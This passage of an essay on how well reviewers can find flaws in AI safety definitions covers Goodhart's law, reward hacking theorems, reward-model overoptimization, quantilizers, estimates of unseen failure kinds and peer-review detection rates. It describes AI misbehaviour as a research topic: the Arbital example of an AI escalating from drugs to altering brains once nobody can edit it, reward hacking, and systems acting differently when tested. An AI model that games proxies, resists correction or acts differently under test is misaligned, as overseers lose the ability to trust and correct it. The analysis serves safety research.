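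Good reviewers can match or exceed an optimizer's search power on the kinds of counterexample they think of, but they find other kinds only by chance. An optimizer can find a harmful action without any concept of danger. If putting a bottle of bleach on the floor saves a few seconds, it can find that action just by comparing scores. The gap is therefore widest for kinds of harm that nobody has thought about, and a review that finds no counterexamples is much stronger evidence in a domain whose dangers people have catalogued for decades.

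An optimizer's search is also limited to the kinds of action it is given. If it only considers ways of carrying a book across a room, it cannot choose to alter its programmers' minds, even though a reviewer might quickly think of that possibility. Designers remove this protection as they give the system more kinds of action, and a review of the narrower system does not cover the additions.

### Why counterexamples may score well

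Counterexamples to a safety definition are often likely to score well. Designers add the definition because the best-scoring behaviours without it would be unacceptable. Acting as they intended usually takes time, money or effort, and a behaviour that meets the wording but not the intention can avoid these demands.

Suppose the robot is scored on speed. The nearest safe place for the bleach is a high shelf 1.5 metres away, which takes ten seconds to reach, while the floor takes two, so the floor scores better. The rule even excludes the shelf, because the book already adds 4 metres to the total displacement, C, and moving the bottle to the shelf would bring it to 5.5 metres.

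Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes what happens when designers respond to such cases by patching. An AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, its range of options grows and it starts planning to administer heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every scheduled drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise administering any psychoactive drug by force, and it plans to build a separate machine that does so, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against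 its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In each round, an unacceptable behaviour X is the best option under the AI's score U, so the programmers subtract a penalty P that covers X. The new best option is often the behaviour most similar to X that P does not cover, because it shares whatever made X score well. If no such behaviour is currently available, the system looks safe and reviewers would find nothing until its options expand again.

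The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must choose behaviour by its consequences, or search in some other way that can find a close substitute. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure of having listed all the relevant substitutes. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against taking the centre square does remove that option, because a person can check that no other square plays the same role. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules of chess define winning exactly.

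A commenter on the article agreed with most of this but questioned its importance. He thought any design that maximises an explicit goal and relies on ad hoc penalties was so plainly unworkable that he did not expect sensible people to build it. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich space anyway, including some designed to avoid it. The two disagree about what people will build, but they largely agree about a system that does search hard under a written constraint.

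Researchers often treat such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the true value plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outside the range in which the score and the true value were related. According to *Embedded Agency*, typical outputs avoid this failure, but optimizing too hard leads away from them. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change abruptly.

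Regressional Goodhart alone reduces the gain from searching but does not make the result worse than no search. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in true value. The best-scoring of a trillion behaviours will have a true value about 5 standard deviations above average, compared with about 7 if the optimizer could select on true value directly.

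El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when errors are long-tailed, because the highest scores then come mostly from very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the formal treatment to cases where the error and the goal are not independent.

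A random sample gives little information about the tail of the error distribution. The errors that determine the choice among a trillion candidates may each occur less than once in a billion cases, so 10,000 cases will look the same whether the tail is long or short. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers should limit optimization on principle, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, and so nobody can measure the tail or locate in advance the point at which optimization becomes harmful.

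### When one reward can stand in for another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when it is safe to optimize one reward function in place of another. A reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does, and a policy's value is its expected total reward. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent could then improve according to the proxy, the function it optimizes, while getting worse according to the true one.

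"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, switching to a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy never leaves the owner worse off. The proxy and the owner's reward are therefore an unhackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth 1 point less to the owner.

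The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so 40% of the time, scores 0.4 under the proxy, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0. The owner values the attic policy at 0.4 and the kitchen policy at 1, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the available policies include all ways of randomising, or any region of them with some volume, then an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of the two rates every policy the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also have volume.

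A second theorem states that for a finite list of policies, a safe and non-trivial proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs a condition missing from the original statement, though the condition excludes only degenerate cases. Even with that condition, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so it doesn't help a designer determine whether their own proxy is safe.

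These results concern reward functions, while a safety definition is usually a pass-or-fail rule. But both raise the same difficulty, because an optimizer working under either one maximises something other than what people want. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is strict. A single misranked pair of behaviours makes two reward functions hackable, even if no training process would ever reach those behaviours, and hackable functions need not lead to hacking in practice.

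*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition takes a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. The paper proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable under this definition. A designer who wants assurance that optimization will do no worse than a known baseline can therefore hope for more than the strict theorems allow.

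*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict analysis from rewards to models of the world. A system that plans with an inaccurate model may find a plan that works well in the model but badly in reality. The paper calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and shows that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For rewards, a finite set of policies guarantees a safe, non-trivial substitute, but for world models it does not. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which errors above a chosen size cannot occur. These results affect the proposals for certified AI described at the start, because their certificates hold only relative to a world model, and a powerful search may find flaws in that model as well as in the definition.

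### A measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value changes as selection on a proxy becomes stronger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, in place of human judges. They called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimized against these models. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and they kept the one the smaller model scored highest.

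To measure how far selection had moved the output from the original distribution, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the best of n answers it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the smaller model and its training data. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. When they optimized by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the curve was R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

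In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In the formula for best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 400 answers and the formula holds far beyond the data, selecting from about 1.3 billion answers would give a result no better than an unselected answer. Tests with up to 400 answers would have shown only improvement.

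Gold reward fell less under the same selection when proxies were larger and trained on more data, so better definitions help. Making the language model larger did not worsen over-optimization, which counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a proxy more. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors cannot alone explain the fall in gold reward, because it would have made gold reward rise steadily.

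The experiment is limited as evidence about safety definitions. It used GPT-3 family models, which are now several generations old, and its gold reward was a learned approximation of human judgement. Choosing among 60,000 answers amounts to about 16 bits of selection, far below the 40 bits in the example. Gao and colleagues measured a gradual loss of average quality, so their curve does not show how often an extreme search would reach a rare disaster.

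*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a geometric explanation for such curves. Training moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, then turns to follow that boundary. The turn leads away from the true reward only if the proxy and the true reward point in sufficiently different directions, which explains why over-optimization sometimes fails to appear. Over-optimization becomes more likely as optimization pressure increases.

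### Whether checking is easier than generating

Counting bits leaves out one possible advantage of reviewers: recognising a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a crossword. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. Wentworth thinks that if he adopted this one assumption, most of his views about AI would come to match Christiano's.

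Checking something is not always easier than producing it. Writing a computer program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. Reviewers don't have to judge every program, though. They can send back any they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. The same policy makes sense for safety definitions, because a short formula has fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed, whether or not the drafter put it there deliberately.

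Sending back obscure work does not catch a flaw in something that looks simple. For these flaws, the defender can add that people can usually confirm them once somebody points them out. Finding a security hole in a large program may take months, but confirming a correct report of one may take an hour. Similarly, a reviewer who hears about the bleach can see at once that the 5-metre rule is unsound.

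Even when a counterexample to a safety definition is easy to check, a reviewer has to find it first. One counterexample is enough to show that a definition is unsound, but showing that it is sound requires accounting for every behaviour it permits. Some flaws may also be too subtle for people to confirm. People would mostly fail to recognise such a flaw even if they were shown it, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none.

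Joe Carlsmith's (2025) essay on automating alignment research divides the field by how people can evaluate the work. Some of the work aims to improve a number. Much of it resembles ordinary science, where experiments and formal methods such as proof-checking expose mistakes, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating that part. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He gives philosophy and futurism as examples of such fields, where disagreements persist, and thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating such work.

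Carlsmith lists formalising the concepts of alignment as conceptual research, so judging whether a definition is sound falls in the part of the field where checking works badly. What belongs in that part can change, since some questions about deception in AI systems became testable by experiment only as the systems improved. He also hopes that automated empirical research will produce better methods for evaluating conceptual work, and he doubts that building AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts requires major conceptual advances.

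### Reviewers with equally strong tools

If an optimizer can search a trillion behaviours, reviewers may be able to use an AI system that searches just as many. The system doesn't need to recognise harm, because reviewers can give it the same score and definition, let it search in a simulation, and judge the behaviour it ranks first themselves. In the example, a copy of the optimizer would pick out the relevant one of the thousand counterexamples among a trillion candidates, and people would have to judge only that one.

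Using an optimizer to search for counterexamples in simulation is a much stronger test than asking people to imagine failures. If the simulation is accurate, the search is as powerful as the finished system's, and people can recognise the harm in what it finds, then failure to find a counterexample is strong evidence that the system won't choose one. It isn't evidence that the definition is sound, because optimizing a different score might lead to one, but that may not matter to a user who needs the definition for only one system.

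Each of these conditions can fail. Designers usually make a system more powerful after testing it. In the table, a reviewer whose copy has 27 bits finds the counterexample about once in a hundred runs, while a finished system with 37 bits chooses it almost every time. The simulation may omit the child, or the search may find behaviour that exploits an error in the simulation, which hides what the system would do in a real house. The system may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

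Recognition is the hardest condition to satisfy. The bleach is easy to judge because everyone knows it is poisonous. A plan to reorganise a company's supply chain is harder to judge because it may do its damage through a hundred small steps, each with a plausible reason. Reviewers can ask a second AI to explain the consequences, as Christiano has suggested. He proposes that the planning system and its supervisor learn from the same data, so that both have the same information. The supervisor might still not use that information to answer people's questions accurately, a problem he has singled out for research.

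### Limiting the optimizer

Designers can also reduce the system's search power. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimization. They mention quantilizers, from a 2016 paper by Taylor, as one alternative to maximizing reward. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of behaviours, such as those a competent person might choose, ranks them by score, and draws one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best 1% instead of taking the single best.

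Let γ(x) be the probability of behaviour x in the base distribution and c(x) its cost, which cannot be negative. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each behaviour in the top fraction by 1/q and gives all the others a probability of zero. So no behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and

expected cost = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

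where Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses x. The bound holds even if every counterexample scores higher than every acceptable behaviour, and nobody has to know which behaviours are the counterexamples.

In the example, let a counterexample cost 1 and everything else 0, so that the expected cost is the probability of choosing a counterexample. That probability is one in a billion under the base distribution. With q = 0.001, or about 10 bits of search power, it is at most one in a million. Each further bit doubles this bound, which reaches 1 at about 30 bits and then no longer limits the probability. Similarly, if an optimizer chooses the best of n random candidates, the chance that it picks a counterexample is at most n times the base rate.

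The bound also makes random testing useful again. If reviewers judge 10,000 behaviours drawn from the base distribution and find no counterexample, the rule of three puts the base rate of counterexamples below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then chooses a counterexample at most 3% of the time. If 300,000 cases pass, the limit falls to 0.1%. No number of random cases would support such a limit for an optimizer with unlimited search, because it might choose a counterexample the sample missed.

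The protection depends on the base distribution. If that distribution describes how careful people deliver books, disasters may be very rare in it. If an advanced AI system generates the behaviours, some may already be dangerous, and the bound only limits how much selection adds to the danger. An outcome a trillion times as bad as an ordinary accident adds a large expected harm even if its probability is one in a billion. The bound also applies to each choice separately, so a fleet of robots that makes a million deliveries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a counterexample, may produce one on average.

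Simpler limits have similar drawbacks. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, penalizing a model for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it did not raise the gold reward at the same distance.

A quantilizer also gives up much of the benefit of search, because its bound applies to excellent behaviours as well as terrible ones. If only one behaviour in a billion would solve a difficult problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will choose it with a probability of at most one in a million. Developers who want the solution will be tempted to lower q, and competitors may not limit their systems at all. A quantilizer could therefore fail Christiano's test of competing with less careful algorithms, even if its bound is correct.

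## Estimating how many counterexamples remain unseen

Reviewers who have found some counterexamples want to know how many are left, just as ecologists want to know how many species they haven't yet seen. The more often a butterfly collector catches a new species, the more species in the area probably remain uncaught. Statisticians have turned this intuition into formulas, which some testers of software and AI systems now use.

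### The chance of a new kind

Suppose reviewers have found 40 counterexamples to the 5-metre rule and sorted them into 15 kinds, such as "puts poison within a child's reach" and "blocks the way out". Eight of the kinds have turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next counterexample is of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / cases seen = 8/40 = 20%

To see why, suppose the 40 counterexamples arrived in random order. The last was of a new kind only if none of the others shared its kind. That is true of 8 of the 40, so the last had a 20% chance of being new, and the next should have nearly the same chance. Alan Turing devised the formula while breaking Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

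The 20% is the chance that the next counterexample will be of a new kind, but that counterexample may take a long time to find. If the 40 counterexamples came from 10,000 behaviours drawn at random, the chance that the next behaviour drawn is a counterexample of a new kind is only 8/10,000, or 0.08%.

An estimate from 40 cases is also very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a proven bound on the error for N independent cases. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

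1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, the error bound is 0.83 for 40 cases, so the true chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. For 10,000 cases, the bound is 0.05. The actual error will often be smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible mixture of kinds.

If reviewers have found no counterexamples, the formula gives no useful estimate. Counting only counterexamples gives 0/0, and counting all the behaviours they examined gives exactly zero, an estimate that a finite search cannot justify. The rule of three still gives an upper limit if the behaviours were a random sample.

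### Extrapolating to a larger search

A related formula estimates how many new kinds a longer search would find. The naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. Their estimate adds and subtracts the entries of Corbet's table in turn:

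118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

If the new search is t times as large as the old one, and Φᵢ is the number of kinds seen exactly i times, the general formula is

new kinds ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

This works well for t up to 1, when the total sample has doubled. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so fast that the estimate can become meaningless. Suppose that of the 15 kinds of counterexample, eight appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other four appeared 3, 5, 8 and 10 times. The formula predicts 5 new kinds among another 40 counterexamples, which is reasonable, but −65,343 new kinds among another 120, which is impossible.

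In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) stabilized the formula by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. They proved that this gives reliable predictions for new samples up to about log n times as large as the original sample of n, and that no method that has to work for every distribution can do better by more than a constant factor. The limit exists because two populations that differ only in kinds too rare to appear in the sample will produce the same table of counts, although a much larger search would reveal the difference.

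This limit is far smaller than an optimizer's search. In the earlier example, reviewers examined 10,000 behaviours and the optimizer ranked a trillion, or 100 million times as many. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the reviewers could use their results to make predictions about roughly 90,000 more behaviours. Ignoring constants, they would have to examine about 41 billion behaviours before they could predict how many new kinds a search of a trillion would find. Even then, they could not predict how harmful those kinds would be.

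Estimating the total number of kinds of counterexample, including those no feasible search would reach, is harder still. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statistical models for this problem assume a known lower limit on how rare a kind can be. If the reviewers of a safety definition knew that limit, they would already know much of what they want to find out.

### Residual risk in software and AI testing

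Software testers can examine far more cases than people who review definitions by hand. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones cause errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where a species might be a part of the program that an input causes to run. The Good–Turing formula then estimates the chance that the next input belongs to a species the fuzzer has not yet produced. Böhme uses this chance to assess residual risk, the risk that remains when testing stops. For example, if a campaign of 10 million inputs ends with 20 species seen once, the estimated chance is two in a million. Testers can also predict how far this estimate would fall if they ran the fuzzer for longer.

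*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when the fuzzer has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This is because an input that exposes the first error must belong to a new species.

Reviewers of a safety definition could copy this by classifying acceptable behaviours too. They might simulate 10,000 deliveries, sort them by what the robot moved and where it put it, and find that 50 kinds of delivery occurred only once. The chance that the next delivery is of a new kind is then about 0.5%. People need to judge only one delivery of each kind, and if every kind is harmless, the chance of a counterexample is at most about 0.5%. But this works only if no kind includes both harmful and harmless deliveries. If "moves a bottle to the floor" is one kind, reviewers may judge a delivery in which the bottle holds water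 and never look at one in which it holds bleach.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the estimate for developers deciding when to stop testing. These developers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. The paper's method gives a bound that holds at every point in the test, so developers can stop whenever it falls below a chosen threshold.

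The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10%. In its simplest form, the gambler's capital grows by 10% after each session without a new kind of failure and falls by 90% after each session with one. If the true chance is above 10%, the gambler loses on average and is unlikely ever to multiply the starting capital by 20. Reaching that multiple therefore justifies stopping with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. If no new kinds of failure appear, this takes 32 sessions, close to the 30 required by the rule of three.

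Li and colleagues tried a refined version on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds with the help of a language model. They drew sessions from this collection at random, so they could calculate the true chance of an unseen failure at each step. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. Only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for containing a failure, so the chance of a new kind of failure was at most about 21% before testing began. Testing thousands of sessions had roughly halved that upper bound. A bound of 10% may be acceptable if new failures are minor annoyances, but it is far too weak if one of them could be a disaster.

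### Why a search for counterexamples breaks the assumptions

All these estimates assume that the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Reviewers instead look where they expect the definition to fail. After one of them reports the bleach, others may think of drain cleaner and weedkiller, which makes this kind of counterexample look common and lowers the Good–Turing estimate. Reporting habits can have an even larger effect. If people publish a counterexample only when it differs from every earlier one, every kind in the record will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be 100% however many kinds remain unseen.

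*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in testing language models. A search that steers toward extreme failures reveals where and how a model fails, but not how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. Patching the definition also makes estimation harder. Each patch changes which behaviours satisfy the definition, so counts from earlier versions may include counterexamples that no longer exist.

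The estimate also depends on how reviewers divide counterexamples into kinds. If they file all 40 under "hurts someone", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they treat every combination of object, room and victim as a separate kind, each kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a milder form of this problem. It groups text by wording, so two paraphrases of one idea can count as different kinds, which makes the estimate too high. The paper therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. Li and colleagues suggest the more practical rule of calling a failure new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. Under this rule, a counterexample to a safety definition is of a new kind if the current patches still permit it. This makes the count useful for deciding what to fix next, but the number of kinds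 then depends on how broadly the drafters write their patches.

The range of possible behaviours also grows with the system's abilities. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the test cases and real use if they know how many times more likely each case is in real use, and if that ratio has an upper limit. A robot that gains internet access after the review can do things that had no chance of appearing in the test, so the ratio has no limit and the correction fails.

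Optimization causes a similar problem even if the robot's abilities stay the same, because it can favour behaviours that were too rare to appear in the test. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any behaviour becomes, so a Good–Turing estimate from random tests would still be useful for it.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores cases in which a system nearly failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures that have not yet occurred. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Prompts can differ in p even if none of them has produced a harmful answer in the test.

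They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above ψ is often close to a straight line:

log(fraction of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts. In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four models from Anthropic's Claude 3 generation, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

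The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the main set of experiments, 72% were. The average error there, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points.

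These forecasts reach much further than log n times the original sample because Jones and colleagues assume a particular shape for the tail. The limit proved by Orlitsky and colleagues applies to methods that must work for every distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they never extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, that test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, and that their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. They also warn that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

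Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the assumption about the tail can fail badly. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and got a probability about 60 times too low.

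Schwarzer and Niekum trace one source of such errors to rare inputs that are missing from the test. In an artificial password game, a language model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that an algorithm has optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one, so the line describes only the milder prompts. Because they built the game so that the forecast would usually fail, it does not show how common the problem is. But they also point out that no forecasting method can predict scores on rare inputs from common inputs alone if scores on the common ones carry little information about scores on the rare ones.

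They propose training the model until its failures become predictable. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A version without the safeguards also made the forecast more accurate, but it raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The language models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems.

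The way people measure a tail can also create its apparent shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) scored the toxicity of model outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Some tails looked heavy because many outputs scored close to 1, but turned out to be light on a scale with no upper limit. According to the paper, a striking tail shape in a small sample can also be pure noise, and a standard test of fit will not detect this.

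To forecast counterexamples this way, reviewers would need a score for how close an acceptable behaviour comes to being unacceptable. For the bleach, they could use the distance between the bottle and the child. They cannot devise a score for a kind of harm nobody has thought of, so the method works best for dangers they already know about.

### What philosophers conclude from a failed search

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science shows that people are bad at thinking of all the plausible theories. Past scientists repeatedly accepted a theory because it explained their evidence better than its known rivals. Other theories would have explained the same evidence equally well, but nobody had thought of them yet, and later scientists adopted some of them. Stanford infers that today's scientists probably also overlook serious alternatives, which he calls the problem of unconceived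 alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, defends the argument against the charge that it is a red herring. He thinks it goes beyond the older observation that many successful theories proved false, because it also explains why science sometimes fails.

Anyone who concludes that a definition is sound because every suspicious case turned out to be harmless relies on a similar process of elimination. Stanford's argument suggests that the list of suspicious cases is probably incomplete. The argument is weak for the warehouse with 1,000 possible deliveries, where reviewers can check every one, and much stronger for a lived-in house.

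*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) argues that failing to find alternatives to a theory can still support it. Its example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles acquire mass. Particle physicists trusted it for decades before anyone observed it directly, partly because nobody had found another theory that fitted the data. The paper proves that, if five conditions hold, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The table applies these conditions to safety definitions, with kinds of counterexample in place of alternative theories.

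| Condition for a scientific theory | Does it carry over to a safety definition? |
|---|---|
| Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one does not change our confidence in the theory | Yes, because a definition is sound exactly when the number of counterexamples is zero |
| The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives | Doubtful |
| More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely | Usually |
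| More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate | Yes |
| For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger one makes both adequacy and a failed search less likely | Yes, if soundness is uncertain and reviewers have some chance of finding a counterexample |

Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the independence condition and proves a more general version of the theorem. For safety definitions, the number of counterexamples is often not independent of how hard they are to find. A definition for a complicated domain may have more counterexamples, and they may also be harder to find. Patching, by contrast, can remove the obvious counterexamples and leave a few obscure ones.

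The basic conclusion about definitions does not need independence, because Bayes' rule already implies that a failed search supports soundness, however difficulty and number are related. In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that non-empirical evidence can confirm a theory. This objection does not apply to a search for counterexamples, which tests the claim of soundness directly and so produces ordinary evidence.

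How much support the search provides is much less clear. Dawid and colleagues admit that failing to find alternatives also suggests the problem is too hard for current science, and may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Likewise, in the earlier example of a review of unknown strength, finding nothing was better evidence that the review was weak than that the definition was sound.

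Tushar Menon objected that the argument gives significant support only if one assumes implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. He and his colleagues had already suggested how a field could justify them. If similar theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, scientists were probably choosing among few alternatives, and they can apply this estimate to a new theory. Dawid and colleagues add that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can measure how strongly the argument supports them. A safety definition for an AI system that nobody has built yet has the same problem.

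## How often reviewers find flaws that are known to be there

Researchers can measure how likely a review is to detect a flaw by planting flaws in a document, giving it to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are, and counting how many they find. They have mostly done this with journal articles, programs and mathematical proofs.

### Reviewers of articles and programs

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not help them find more.

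Schroter et al. (2008) ran a larger test with reviewers for the BMJ, also a medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, says that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report, and that the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three reports.

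These reviewers therefore found about 30% of the major errors. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each error, the chance of finding at least one is 96% for a paper with nine errors and 30% for a paper with one. The same reviewer could be very good at showing that a rough first draft of a safety definition is unsound, but poor at finding the last counterexample after several rounds of patching.

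Reviewers seem no better at finding errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Controlled studies of software inspection found similar or somewhat higher rates. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. On average they found about a third of the errors, and individuals varied greatly. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professionals and 42 students look for faults in four small programs by reading the code or running tests. They found about half the faults, and the professionals found more by reading than by testing.

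### Programs that fail together

The best evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes is the experiment mentioned earlier, which used 27 versions of a program. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the versions from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main run of a million tests.

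Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and in a preliminary analysis about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Reviewers of a safety definition can likewise leave out a case when they list the kinds of harm it might permit.

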